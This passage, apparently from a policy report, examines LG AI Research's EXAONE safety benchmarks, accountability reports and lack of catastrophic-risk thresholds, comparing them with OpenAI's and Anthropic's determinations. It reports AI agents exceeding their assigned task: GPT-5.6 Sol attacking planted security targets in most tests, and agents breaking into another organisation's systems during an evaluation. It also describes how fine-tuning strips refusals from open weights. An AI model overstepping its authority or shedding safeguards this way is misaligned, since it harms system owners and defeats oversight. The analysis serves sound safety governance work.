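K-EXAONE 2.0 closed most of that gap in seven months. The *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report* (Choi, Choi et al., 2026) lists safety in Korean contexts among the aims of the new training and safety among the model's clearest strengths.

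However, K-EXAONE 2.0's score of 99.8 on KGC-SAFETY, LG's own test, means only four or five unsafe answers out of 2,260, which leaves little room to measure further progress. That test also accounts for most of the model's lead over Qwen3.5 in the average, since the lead was 7.8 points on LG's test and 3.4 on the outside one. The 89.5 on the outside test is therefore a better guide than the 94.6 average to how the model handles dangerous requests.

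Even this figure comes from LG. Scale AI and the institute released 791 of the test's 1,235 tasks, including the harmful requests and the grading criteria, before LG released the new model. A developer could train on these tasks, or on close copies, and score much higher without making its model much safer. There is no evidence that LG did this, but the score rose from 60.9 to 89.5 in one generation, so someone should check whether it did.

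K-EXAONE 2.0 works in ten languages, adding French, Italian, Polish and Portuguese to its predecessor's six. As LG described them in early 2026, its red teaming and KGC-SAFETY covered only the original six.

LG lists the model's limits on the model page, in nearly the same words it used for the first K-EXAONE. The model may produce harmful or personal information, biased answers, faulty sentences and outdated facts. These limits apply to language models in general, and LG could have listed them without testing anything. LG also says that users may not try to make the model produce content that violates its ethics principles, but the Apache 2.0 license does not require users to comply.

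Another gap is that ROK-FORTRESS uses only text. Lee and colleagues mention a separate Korean test, KSAFE-MM, in which images tied to Korean culture made attacks more successful. According to LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026), the company built its open image-reading model by adding a component to the EXAONE 4.0 design. Because EXAONE 4.0 did so badly on text alone, the newer model's scores on a test like KSAFE-MM are worth knowing.

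The simplest independent check of K-EXAONE 2.0 would use the 444 non-public ROK-FORTRESS tasks. The Korea AI Safety Institute helped make the test and could run these tasks on the open weights without LG's permission. For K-EXAONE 2.5, it would need only an ordinary API key. A score close to 89.5 would show the improvement is real, and a much lower one would show the model had mostly learned the public questions.

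## What the accountability reports account for

Most of what outsiders know about LG's ethics committee, project assessments, data checks and safety tests comes from the three accountability reports LG AI Research has published. The laboratory decides what goes into each. The reports contain a good deal of information, but accountability normally requires more than publishing it.

### Explaining and answering to someone

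In a widely used definition, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum (*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007). The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, when a minister appears before a parliamentary committee about a hospital that ran out of money, the committee can ask for the accounts, reject the minister's explanation and perhaps help to end the minister's career.

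In the 2025 report, LG AI Research defines accountability as a responsibility that goes beyond the law, to act and decide responsibly and to explain those decisions transparently. The Korean edition has a slightly weaker definition, that a company should be able to explain how it acted and decided. Both definitions include the actor's duty to explain but leave out the forum that hears the explanation, so a company could meet either one even if nobody read its report. Bovens thought transparency was not enough, because publishing information doesn't mean that anyone in particular will examine it.

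LG also stresses that the reports are voluntary, writing in its summary of the 2023 report that the activities in it mattered because no law required them. This doesn't rule out accountability, since Bovens accepts that an actor can take on the obligation itself, for instance by agreeing to an audit. But it means LG can drop a measure, change a definition or stop publishing without breaking any enforceable promise.

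### Who could question LG

The 2025 report is addressed to "stakeholders" and gives an email address for them to write to. Customers who dislike LG's answer can buy from another company. LG has not published any questions it received or its replies, so readers can't benefit from one another's questions.

UNESCO seems a natural place to scrutinize LG's reports because LG reports against its Recommendation. According to a 2024 LG press release, UNESCO chose LG AI Research in November 2023 as its first Korean partner for putting the Recommendation into practice. The laboratory then joined UNESCO's business council, whose members include Microsoft, Telefónica and Salesforce. UNESCO's staff therefore know LG's work well enough to ask good questions, but they are also developing an online ethics course with the company, which gives them a reason to soften any criticism. LG has not published a UNESCO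 assessment of any of its three reports.

The laboratory also counts the discussions on AI governance it takes part in. MyDaily, a Korean news site, reported 24 for 2024, and LG AI Research reports more than 30 for 2025, including hearings at the National Assembly and a committee of the Supreme Court. LG mostly seems to attend as a speaker or adviser. At a government meeting on regulation, for instance, its head of strategy, Youchul Kim, asked for clear standards on training AI with public examination questions. This was ordinary lobbying, and the government wasn't asking LG to explain itself.

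The office of US senator Mark Warner came closer to being a forum when it sent LG AI Research written questions and published the answers. One question was about the specific resources LG had given independent media and civil society to verify media, produce authenticated media and educate the public. LG answered partly by describing the free AI education it gives more than 30,000 young people and professionals each year, and added that an ethical AI ecosystem could grow through self-regulation once citizens became critical observers. An outsider chose the question, and readers can judge whether the answer fits. But a senator has little power over a Korean laboratory beyond embarrassing it.

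Bovens's definition fits the laboratory's internal arrangements better. A project team explains its risks in the ethical impact assessment, the AI Ethics Office can question the team, and the AI Ethics Committee can make a final decision. A researcher at LG is therefore probably more accountable to the laboratory than the laboratory is to the public, which sees only yearly totals.

### Three reports compared

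The table uses the laboratory's own summaries for the 2023 and 2024 reports. Staff gave the survey scores.

| | 2023 report | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2024 | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 |
| Project reviews | selected tasks | more than 70 projects, 229 risks | about 60 projects, 219 risks |
| Main data problems | no ranking | copyright, privacy of sensitive data | unrepresentative data, copyright, poor preparation |
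| Need for AI ethics | 4.6 | 4.6 | no survey |
| Staff's own practice | 3.8 | 4.0 | no survey |
| The laboratory's practice | 3.8 | 4.2 | no survey |
| Safety and fairness of models | work on measures of social bias | red-teaming results for EXAONE 3.5 | KGC-SAFETY score for K-EXAONE |
| Admitted shortfalls | limits of AI technology in general | some risks unresolved, practice behind awareness | 39 open risks, staff complaints |
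| Main additions | three-step risk process | assessment of every project, data compliance framework | AI Safety Task Force, K-AUT |

LG has become more candid over the three years. In its summary of the 2024 report, LG AI Research admitted only that some risks were still unresolved. A year later, it published completion rates and criticism from its own staff.

Readers can follow only the project figures from year to year, and even these have gaps. In 2024, LG named the privacy of sensitive data as one of the two main issues. In 2025, LG doesn't name privacy as a problem, and the chart's three unlabelled data problems account for only 7, 4 and 4 percent of all risks. Privacy problems may have become rarer, or teams may have recorded them under another heading, but LG doesn't explain which.

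The staff survey is a clearer case of a measure that disappeared. LG took the rise in practice scores from 2023 to 2024 as a sign that its assessments, seminars and reports were having a tangible effect. That is possible, but staff who have just attended a seminar may rate themselves higher without working differently. The 2025 interviews were a sensible way to find out why practice lagged behind awareness. However, LG now surveys all staff only in even-numbered years, so readers can't check whether the improvement continued into 2025. LG explained the change and plans another full survey for 2026, which the next report should include.

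The safety measures changed most. LG AI Research's *Inclusive AI*, another summary of the 2024 report, presents red-teaming results for EXAONE 3.5 on internal and external datasets. The following year LG replaced these with KGC-SAFETY and published no score on it for EXAONE 3.5. KGC-SAFETY may well be a better test, but if a developer changes its test with every new model, nobody can tell whether its models are getting safer. Running the old models on the new benchmark would solve this, as LG did for EXAONE 4.0.

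LG's 2023 report compared the company's practice with UNESCO's Recommendation, the Korean ethics guidelines and the Digital Bill of Rights, a Korean government charter from 2023. The 2025 appendix covers only the first two.

### The index of UNESCO articles

The appendix to the 2025 report has a 25-row table for the UNESCO Recommendation. Each row names a group of articles, describes their theme and lists the pages where LG considers that it addresses that theme. Companies often include such an index in sustainability reports, and it helps readers find relevant passages.

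The row on human oversight, which covers articles 35 and 36, shows its limits. Under article 35, states should ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be attributed to a person or a legal entity, and oversight includes public oversight. Under article 36, people may rely on AI systems but can't hand over final responsibility to them, and as a rule AI systems shouldn't make life-and-death decisions. For this row, LG lists pages 4, 12 to 17, 19, 20 and 22.

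| Page | Content | Bearing on human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The humanity and fairness principles | Slight. The commitment to operate as humans intend is on page 5, which LG doesn't list |
| 12 | The ethics bodies | Executives make the final decision on ethical issues |
| 13–14 | K-AUT, red teaming, KGC-SAFETY | "Loss of AI control" is an example of a future risk |
| 15–17 | The ethical impact assessment | Each fix has a person in charge |
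| 19 | EXAONE Nexus | Lawyers make the final judgement and take responsibility for it |
| 20 | LG Electronics | Executives oversee the company's AI through a committee |
| 22 | LG U+ | Reviewers approve a service or send it back |

Page 19 is good evidence for article 36 because it describes a machine's recommendation and a person who must decide. The assessment pages are partial evidence for article 35. None of the pages describes oversight by the public or a rule about life-and-death decisions. The lack of such a rule matters because Youchul Kim told a United Nations summit in July 2025 that EXAONE had cut the time to find a treatment for an individual patient from two weeks to one minute. A doctor presumably still makes the decision, but the report doesn't describe this, and the page with Kim's remark isn't in the row.

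Other rows are weaker. For UNESCO's policy articles on the environment (84 to 86), LG lists pages 4 and 13 to 17. Those pages mention a "more sustainable" society and "sustainable innovation", and otherwise use the word "environment" only for the settings in which people use software. The relevant material is in K-AUT, which has a group of five categories on environmental harm (page 53) and a category for hiding or understating the environmental impact of training AI (page 55). The report does not include a figure for the energy used to train EXAONE.

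In 17 of the 25 rows, LG lists the three pages on the ethical impact assessment, for themes including privacy, gender, health and international cooperation. The pages consist of a general description, totals and two quotations from staff. They don't show that any team considered gender, for example, although an assessment of every project could touch on all of these themes.

LG's first index has the same weakness. In 2023, LG listed two pages for UNESCO's articles on ethical impact assessment, although it reviewed only selected tasks at the time. The row looks almost the same in the 2025 index, although the assessment had by then become mandatory for every project. A more useful index would add a column marked "done", "partly done" or "not done", with a sentence of explanation. LG would then probably mark human oversight "partly done", because public oversight is missing.

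Press coverage has made too much of this reporting. The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Releases Ethics Accountability Report* includes the claim that LG is the only company in the world to have reported every year since 2023 on how it implements the Recommendation. This narrow claim may be true, because the Recommendation is addressed mainly to governments and few companies would think to organise a report around it. Confirming it would require checking the reports of every large AI company, and there is no sign that anyone has done so. Other companies do report yearly on AI ethics. Microsoft, also a member of the UNESCO business council, began a yearly report on responsible AI in 2024.

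### Who checks the figures

LG AI Research writes and publishes the accountability report, and the 2025 table of contents doesn't list a statement from an outside auditor. LG judged that it had completed fixes for 180 of the 219 risks, and nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed that count.

LG's 2023 report on environmental, social and governance matters, which covers subjects such as climate and workplace safety, lists a third party's verification statement among its appendices. LG has not announced a similar check of its AI ethics report.

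An auditor could check the project figures with little work by drawing 30 of the 180 completed fixes at random and asking to see the new data, replaced component or signed contract for each. If LG had wrongly marked 18 of the 180 as complete, the auditor would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of them. This wouldn't show whether the teams had identified the right risks, but it would provide evidence for the completion rate beyond LG's own claim.

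LG uses outside evidence for its models' abilities. In the chapter on sharing models, LG AI Research writes that ethical accountability begins with objective and transparent verification of performance, and that it didn't rely only on its own tests. It then gives EXAONE 4.0's results on public benchmarks in mathematics and science and cites rankings by Microsoft and the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Using outside evidence is a good principle, but in the same report LG relies on its own benchmark for safety.

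The 2025 report mentions outside certificates for other LG companies. LG U+ obtained certification for all its AI services in June 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. LG AI Research doesn't report a similar certificate for itself.

### The certificate for a home hub

The other certificate went to LG ThinQ On, an LG Electronics smart speaker that controls household appliances and uses generative AI to converse. The certificate comes from IEEE CertifAIEd, a programme run by the standards body IEEE SA that assesses the ethics of AI systems in four areas: accountability, privacy, transparency and algorithmic bias. The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Selected as Ethics Certification Partner* reported that LG AI Research had signed a contract to operate the programme. The laboratory became the first authorised assessor in Korea in September 2024.

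The process works as follows:

1. The applicant settles which product and uses the certificate will cover, applies and signs a contract.
2. The authorised assessor examines the product against the four headings.
3. IEEE SA verifies the assessment itself in three stages.
4. IEEE SA awards the mark.

In this case LG Electronics was the applicant and LG AI Research was the assessor. The two companies belong to the same group and share a brand and an interest in a favorable result, so the assessment alone would not be independent. The third step is meant to correct this. LG describes it as a check on the assessment's objectivity and reliability, which sounds like a review of the file, not a new test of the speaker. Such a review can catch a missing document or a weak argument, but it is less likely to catch a problem the assessor never wrote down.

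Even so, nothing else in the report comes as close to Bovens's full definition. LG had to explain itself to a named body that could question the explanation, judge it and refuse the mark. IEEE SA isn't a detached judge, since it describes LG as a formal collaborator and has published an admiring article about the 2025 report. But a careless certificate for the first product in the programme would have damaged IEEE SA's own reputation.

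LG published a summary of the findings, without scores or the reviewers' questions. The evidence under accountability includes an ethics secretariat and a mandatory company policy, and the evidence under transparency includes the user manual. Under algorithmic bias, LG lists measures for Korean speakers and plans to adapt the product to other regions. These plans are weak evidence that the product treats people fairly, though this matters less while the speaker is used mainly in Korea.

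LG AI Research overstates what the certificate shows when it writes that the risk of wrong or biased conclusions has been blocked in advance and that safety exceeds international standards. An assessment under four headings (responsibility, privacy, openness and bias) can't establish that, and any product with generative AI will sometimes be wrong. The certificate doesn't cover the EXAONE models that anyone can download or the figures in the accountability report. LG plans to extend this kind of verification to other products in the group, and it would be more convincing if an assessor from outside LG did the work.

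### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means using published principles and ethical activities in place of rules that would restrict what an organisation does. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in 2019 against a European Union expert group on which he had served. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons. The group's final guidelines described them only as critical concerns. In his view, the industry was using the ethical debate to delay effective law.

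LG has principles, seminars, a course with UNESCO and a taxonomy with 226 categories, but the report on 2025 doesn't describe any model that the ethics process delayed or refused. New employees learn in training to see AI ethics as "tangible business competitiveness", and LG presents the IEEE certificate as proof that ethical compliance is an asset that improves its products. Neither idea is dishonest, and this may even be the best way to persuade engineers. But defending ethics as good for business gives staff no argument for it when it would hurt the business.

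LG's best reply to the charge of ethics washing is that it published its unfinished fixes and its employees' complaints. When LG launched the 2025 report, LG AI Research's *A New Benchmark for Trust at the India AI Summit* promised that the report would describe real difficulties as well as commitments, and LG partly kept that promise.

The reply is good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of constraint, because these admissions do LG little harm. Most readers will think that 82 percent is a respectable completion rate, and complaints about an unclear questionnaire don't frighten customers. The 2025 report includes a more awkward number, EXAONE 4.0's score on KGC-SAFETY, but only in a chart of K-EXAONE's results in the chapter on sharing models. LG doesn't explain why the score is so low or what the people who downloaded the model should do.

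The charge does not hold for training data, because LG's ban on the worst-graded datasets is a real constraint that rules out material its competitors may be using. LG could answer the charge for model releases by documenting one case in which an ethical finding changed what it published or when. It would not need to name the project.

Some of LG's other problems come from loose wording. A summary of the 2025 report, LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust*, attributed the whole EXAONE family's 8.8 million downloads to a single model. LG Electronics already guards against this kind of exaggeration with guidelines on "AI washing", which set out when marketing staff may describe a product as AI. Review committees in each division check the use of the term from the planning stage. The company says the guidelines have cut legal review from about two weeks to three days. LG AI Research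 could check its ethics claims in the same way before it publishes the next report.

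## What a catastrophic-risk determination needs, and what LG has

A catastrophic-risk determination is a recorded judgement, by a named decision-maker, that a model is above or below a stated danger threshold, with stated consequences. Two American companies made such determinations in September 2026, which can be compared with LG's system. LG AI Research publishes a score for how safely its models answer, a legal grade for training data and a yearly count of the risks its project teams record.

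### The five elements

Suppose a laboratory worries that its next model could help with a chemical attack. To settle the matter, it needs five things:

1. A threat scenario, which describes who would do the harm, how, and what stops them now. Here it might be a chemistry graduate who wants to make a known nerve agent but lacks the practical skill.
2. A capability threshold, meaning the amount of help that would be too much. The laboratory might set it at the point where most such graduates succeed at work they would otherwise fail.
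3. A dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests what the model could do for a capable attacker when it does not refuse. The laboratory might train the refusals out of a copy and ask chemists whether its advice would get the graduate past the hard steps.
4. A named decision-maker, who reads the results and decides which side of the threshold the model is on.
5. A consequence fixed in advance, for example that the laboratory won't publish the weights of a model above the threshold.

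Testers need a scenario to know what to test and a threshold to know whether a result is alarming. If the consequence of crossing the threshold hasn't been decided when the results arrive, people who want the release can argue that this particular result doesn't matter.

Developers usually publish these elements in a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties danger thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. The August 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered twelve of these policies, including Naver's but none from LG. (METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models.) The policies shared capability thresholds, protection of the weights against theft, limits on deployment, and conditions for halting. Protection against theft would do little for LG because it gives its weights away, so it would have to rely more on the thresholds and the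 halting conditions.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has a Critical level for cyberattack capabilities, above its High level. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal.

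In August 2026, OpenAI announced that early results for Astra, which was still in development, were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the tests behind the final decision. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

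Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. It released the model on 3 September, at first limiting the advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed the added measures, including an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model stays within its instructions) that can block a model from internal use.

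This decision has weak points. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while the published evidence describes one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to use judgement and chose the more cautious reading. The announcement attributes the decision to "we" and doesn't name a person or committee. OpenAI itself also judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. Still, an outsider can compare the threshold with the evidence and disagree with the decision.

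### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic (2026), a model at CB-1 can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of an earlier Anthropic decision, described CB-2 as the point at which a model lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon.

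In its *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It reasoned that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with a broad set of biological safeguards, which also limit some research abilities with both good and harmful uses.

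Anthropic also placed two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, at CB-1 and below CB-2, but gave them narrower safeguards. The safeguards therefore depend partly on how close Anthropic thinks a model is to the next threshold. That is sensible, but it leaves more to judgement than a reader would expect from the labels.

MCNAIR found that the earlier CB-2 decision, on Mythos 5.1, rested mostly on the model's performance in red teaming with experts and non-experts. Such tests are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested its ability to do AI research. METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

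Anthropic can also change its own thresholds. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research.

So neither company is a model of independence, and LG could match them without an outside regulator or a new institution.

| Element | OpenAI on Astra | Anthropic on Opus 5.5 | LG on EXAONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Attacks on well-defended systems, by a user or by the model itself | A person with basic training makes a known weapon, or an expert team makes a new one | A list of dangers, with one sentence on each |
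| Capability threshold | Critical | CB-1 and CB-2 | None published |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Exploit tests and expert-led attacks | Automated tests and tests with experts | None published |
| Decision-maker | The company, with no name in the announcement | The company, with no name in the summary | AI Ethics Committee, for ethical issues in general |
| Consequence | Delay, stronger safeguards, limited access | Safeguards matched to the level | None tied to a danger level |

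### The dangers in K-AUT

LG comes closest to meeting the threat-scenario requirement, because its risk list, K-AUT, covers most of the dangers in frontier safety frameworks. The appendix to LG AI Research's 2025 report includes categories for explosives and toxic substances, for biological weapons, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Other categories cover terrorist attacks, malicious code, hacking, and attacks on power grids and telecommunications.

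The first five categories in the Future Risk domain cover AI agents that collude with one another, escape human oversight, cause serious errors in automated decisions, exceed their authority, or extend their own capabilities without permission. Later categories include disabling the safety mechanisms of very advanced AI and using AI with bioengineering to create biological hazards.

The other categories are more mixed. Eleven of the 36 are about global governance, including technology monopolies and "data colonialism", and two nearly identical ones are about brain-computer interfaces. Falsely claiming to be conscious has the same standing as an AI copying itself without permission.

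LG describes its category on CBRN weapons in one sentence, as the risk that someone uses AI to develop them. The description doesn't specify who that person is, what they already know or which obstacle the model would remove. A student's question about the history of gas warfare and a request for laboratory help both touch on this category. LG's five criteria for each category make it more precise, but they define an unacceptable answer, while CB-1 defines a dangerous amount of help.

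Written answers are a poor test for the categories on agents, because a model could write a sensible paragraph about respecting the limits of its authority and still exceed them. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of the tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after its agents had broken into another organisation's systems during a real evaluation.

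Under the K-AUT category "Violation of AI Safety Regulations", LG lists the risk that high-risk AI systems spread through "indiscriminate distribution", which only a developer or distributor could carry out. This is the closest the list comes to the question of whether LG should publish a model, and LG can't answer that by asking the model ten questions.

### No published threshold

K-AUT lists subjects for testers to ask about, but it doesn't set a level at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish. LG has not published a minimum KGC-SAFETY score for release. EXAONE 4.0 scored 58.0, and its weights stayed public.

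LG uses a threshold for data, keeping C-grade datasets out of training. A similar rule for models would need a grade for dangerous capabilities and a level at which LG keeps the weights private.

LG's ethics staff know about these dangers. In slides from October, LG AI Research (2024) listed cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks of general-purpose AI and noted that rapid development was outpacing regulation.

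The most relevant public comment from LG's leadership came from co-head Honglak Lee on 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive urged companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Lee said he had seen no evidence that companies were slowing down, but he thought they were becoming more careful in internal testing and more cautious about releases because of concerns over model risks and cyberattacks (Nam, 2026, *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models*). He was describing the industry, and the article doesn't mention a threshold or a release rule at LG.

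As of September 2024, LG also had not signed the main voluntary agreement on the subject, although South Korea co-hosted the summit that produced it. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The 16 signatories included Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models that LG uses as a comparison. Signing would not have guaranteed that LG was careful, but it would have required LG to write down a threshold or explain publicly why it hadn't.

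### Thirty questions out of 2,260

Of the 226 categories, the three most directly related to mass-casualty weapons are hazardous substances, biological weapons and CBRN weapons. Each has ten items, so together they account for 30 of the 2,260 items in KGC-SAFETY.

If every item counts equally, a model that failed all 30 and passed everything else would score

(2,260 − 30) / 2,260 = 98.7 percent.

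That is higher than the 96.1 that LG presented as a high safety standard for K-EXAONE. The published results are consistent with every item counting equally, since weighting K-EXAONE's four domain scores by the number of items in each gives 96.1, while a simple average of the four gives 95.9.

K-EXAONE could have failed at most 24 of the 30 items. The 20 on hazardous substances and biological weapons belong to the Universal Human Values domain, where its score of 97.5 means 14 unsafe answers in 550, so it could have failed at most 14 of them. The ten on CBRN weapons belong to Social Safety, where it gave 23 unsafe answers in 750, so it could have failed all ten.

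It almost certainly failed far fewer, because developers usually train hardest against the most obvious dangers. But readers shouldn't have to guess, and LG could settle it by publishing three numbers.

The total is more informative for K-EXAONE 2.0, which gave at most five unsafe answers on the whole benchmark and therefore answered at least 25 of the 30 items safely. The evidence is still limited because only six of the 30 items are adversarial, compared with 389 disguised requests about weapons and explosives in ROK-FORTRESS.

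LG could also adopt a rule from EXAONE Nexus, which gives a dataset the lowest score among its sources. If LG counted only the lowest of the 226 category scores, the hypothetical model with 30 failures would score 0 instead of 98.7. With only ten questions per category, the lowest score would be noisy, so LG would need more questions in the weapons categories, but the score would at least reflect the failures that matter most.

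### Refusal and capability

Even a perfect score on the 30 items would show only that the model declined or answered safely, not what it could do for someone who got past its refusals.

OpenAI's figures for Astra show that a model can be better at refusing harmful requests and also more capable of causing harm. On a set of cyber requests designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Astra is much safer by this measure, yet OpenAI placed it at Critical and had assessed Sol at the lower level, High. OpenAI had to measure both Astra's greater ability and the refusals that safeguard against it.

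A simple calculation shows why the distinction matters more for open models. Suppose a model's danger is the share of harmful requests it answers, multiplied by how much its answers would help on a scale from 0 to 100. Model A refuses 60 percent of harmful requests but has little relevant knowledge, while Model B refuses 99 percent and has a lot.

| | Refusal rate | Help if it answers | Danger with refusals | Danger without refusals |
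|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Model B | 99% | 80 | 0.8 | 80 |

Model B is one-fifth as dangerous as Model A with its refusals intact and eight times as dangerous without them. The numbers are invented, and the formula is crude because a real attacker would keep rephrasing the request. A safety benchmark like KGC-SAFETY mostly measures the first column, and a person who downloads the weights can change the values in that column.

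Safety training mostly teaches a model when to decline, and much of the underlying knowledge stays in the weights. Research from 2025 and 2026 has repeatedly found that a modest amount of further training removes most of an open model's refusals and leaves its other abilities largely intact. Users can also edit the weights directly, without retraining. This takes some skill and hardware, but others can then download the altered copy.

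LG's safety training is still worth doing. It protects ordinary users of the unaltered model and stops people who would give up after one try. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to give longer-lasting protection because the model has less to recall, though a user can still supply that material in documents. Neither method removes the need to measure what the model can do.

LG could begin a dangerous-capability evaluation for EXAONE by training a copy of K-EXAONE 2.0 to comply with every request, then giving it the ROK-FORTRESS weapons tasks. Because the copy would not refuse, the result would mostly reflect the model's knowledge. Anthropic similarly tested a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to see how well it could run a covert influence campaign.

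Chemists and biologists would then have to judge whether the answers would help a real person, because written tasks can overstate or understate how much they would help. The first stage would cost little compared with training a 750-billion-parameter model.

### Trailing the frontier

LG could reasonably reply that OpenAI and Anthropic test for these dangers because they build the strongest models in the world, and LG doesn't. Microsoft estimated in late 2025 that EXAONE was 5.9 months behind the frontier. LG's later comparisons don't update that figure, because they mostly compare scores with open Chinese models and don't estimate how far behind the frontier EXAONE is in time.

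Those open models strengthen the reply. GLM-5.3 beat even K-EXAONE 2.5 on most tests of agents. An attacker who wants an open model would presumably choose the best one, so another model of similar ability adds little danger. On this view, LG should assess how much risk a release adds beyond that of the models anyone can already download. If it adds very little, weeks of expert testing would waste money that LG could spend on red teaming.

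Anthropic adjusts its scrutiny to how close a model is to the frontier. It used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities, without experts or human participants, because the model is not at the frontier. It reasoned that Haiku was well below stronger Claude models, which were also below CB-2.

This is a good argument for doing a smaller evaluation, but not for skipping it. Anthropic's shortcut works because someone had already tested the stronger models thoroughly. To use the same shortcut, LG would need a published determination for an open model such as GLM-5.3 and tests showing that EXAONE was no more capable in the dangerous areas. A refusal rate can't show that a release adds little risk, because that depends on the model's capabilities.

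Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5, its fast small model, as meeting the lower threshold, CB-1. If a small model can significantly help a person with basic training make a known weapon, that ability is no longer limited to the largest systems, and K-EXAONE 2.0 may have it too. Haiku comes from a laboratory with stronger models and different training data, so the comparison is a reason to test K-EXAONE 2.0 but far from proof that it meets the threshold.

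At CB-1, Anthropic uses automated filters on requests and answers, which don't work for downloaded weights. If a model LG planned to release openly crossed CB-1, LG would therefore have fewer options, mainly keeping the weights private or retraining the model without the dangerous knowledge.

A company can also lag on average but lead in one area. LG works on chemistry and drug discovery, and Nam reported that its EXAONE Discovery model screened 420,000 candidate substances for a hair-loss treatment in one day, a process that usually takes 22 months. Searches for useful and toxic molecules can require similar methods. LG presented Discovery as an industrial tool, and the risk is much smaller if only LG companies can use it. But comparing Discovery with the best chatbots does not show whether it is safe to share.

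### How quickly the gap closes

The reply depends on time, and dangerous capabilities have been arriving quickly. OpenAI released its first model treated as High for cyber capabilities in February 2026 and placed Astra at Critical about seven months later, on 1 September. Adding Microsoft's 5.9-month figure to each date gives a rough estimate of when EXAONE would reach the same levels.

| Level at OpenAI | Date | Same level 5.9 months later | Nearest EXAONE model |
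|---|---|---|---|
| High | February 2026 | about August 2026 | K-EXAONE 2.0, 31 July 2026 |
| Critical | 1 September 2026 | late February 2027 | LG's promised model, January 2027 |

This extrapolates from a single figure, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Microsoft's estimate is a year old and covers general ability, and cyberattack skills may take longer to copy. LG's smaller budget could widen the gap, and publicly available methods could narrow it. If the true lag in cyber skills is a full year, EXAONE would reach High in early 2027 and Critical in September 2027. That would give LG several more months, which is still a short time for a company that has not published a threshold.

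Lim's promise for January and the coding results for K-EXAONE 2.0 both point towards a smaller gap. *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* (Kwon and Seo, 2026) reports that the model's average scores on the main tests were 30 percent higher than the first K-EXAONE's. Coding is the ability most closely related to finding and exploiting software flaws. If LG plans to reach the frontier in January, it can't also rely on being far behind it as a reason not to test.

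An open model can also become more dangerous after its release. People who download K-EXAONE 2.0 can train it further, connect it to better tools and run it on cheaper hardware two years from now. The gap on the day of release is therefore a poor guide to what someone could eventually do with the weights.

The threshold is the most urgent part, because it takes time to write and is less trustworthy if LG writes it late. OpenAI had defined Critical before Astra's first alarming results came in, so it knew what to compare them with and had a reason to delay. If the January model finds unknown software flaws in testing, LG will have to decide how many are too many while Lim's deadline passes. It would be better to set that number now, along with a rule that a model above it stays behind the API until someone has reviewed the result.

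## Who can stop an EXAONE release

A rule that keeps a dangerous model behind an API works only if someone at LG has release authority, the power to approve, delay or refuse a release. Many bodies in AI companies have a say in releases without having this authority. The quickest way to tell whether a body has it is to ask what happens to a release if the body objects or never answers.

### Four powers over a release

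| Power | If its holder objects | If its holder never answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead |
| Requiring a review | The release goes ahead once the review is complete | The release waits |
| Refusing | The release stops | The release goes ahead |
| Approving | The release stops | The release waits |

Suppose LG finishes its January model on a Friday and plans to publish the weights on Monday, but one tester thinks the model could help someone attack a hospital's computers. An adviser can write a memo, but LG can still publish on Monday. A reviewer can make the team record the risk and give it a priority, but the team can then publish on schedule. A committee with the power to refuse can stop the release, but only if someone tells it in time. If LG needs the committee's approval, the release is blocked until the committee signs off, so the committee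 doesn't have to act to stop it.

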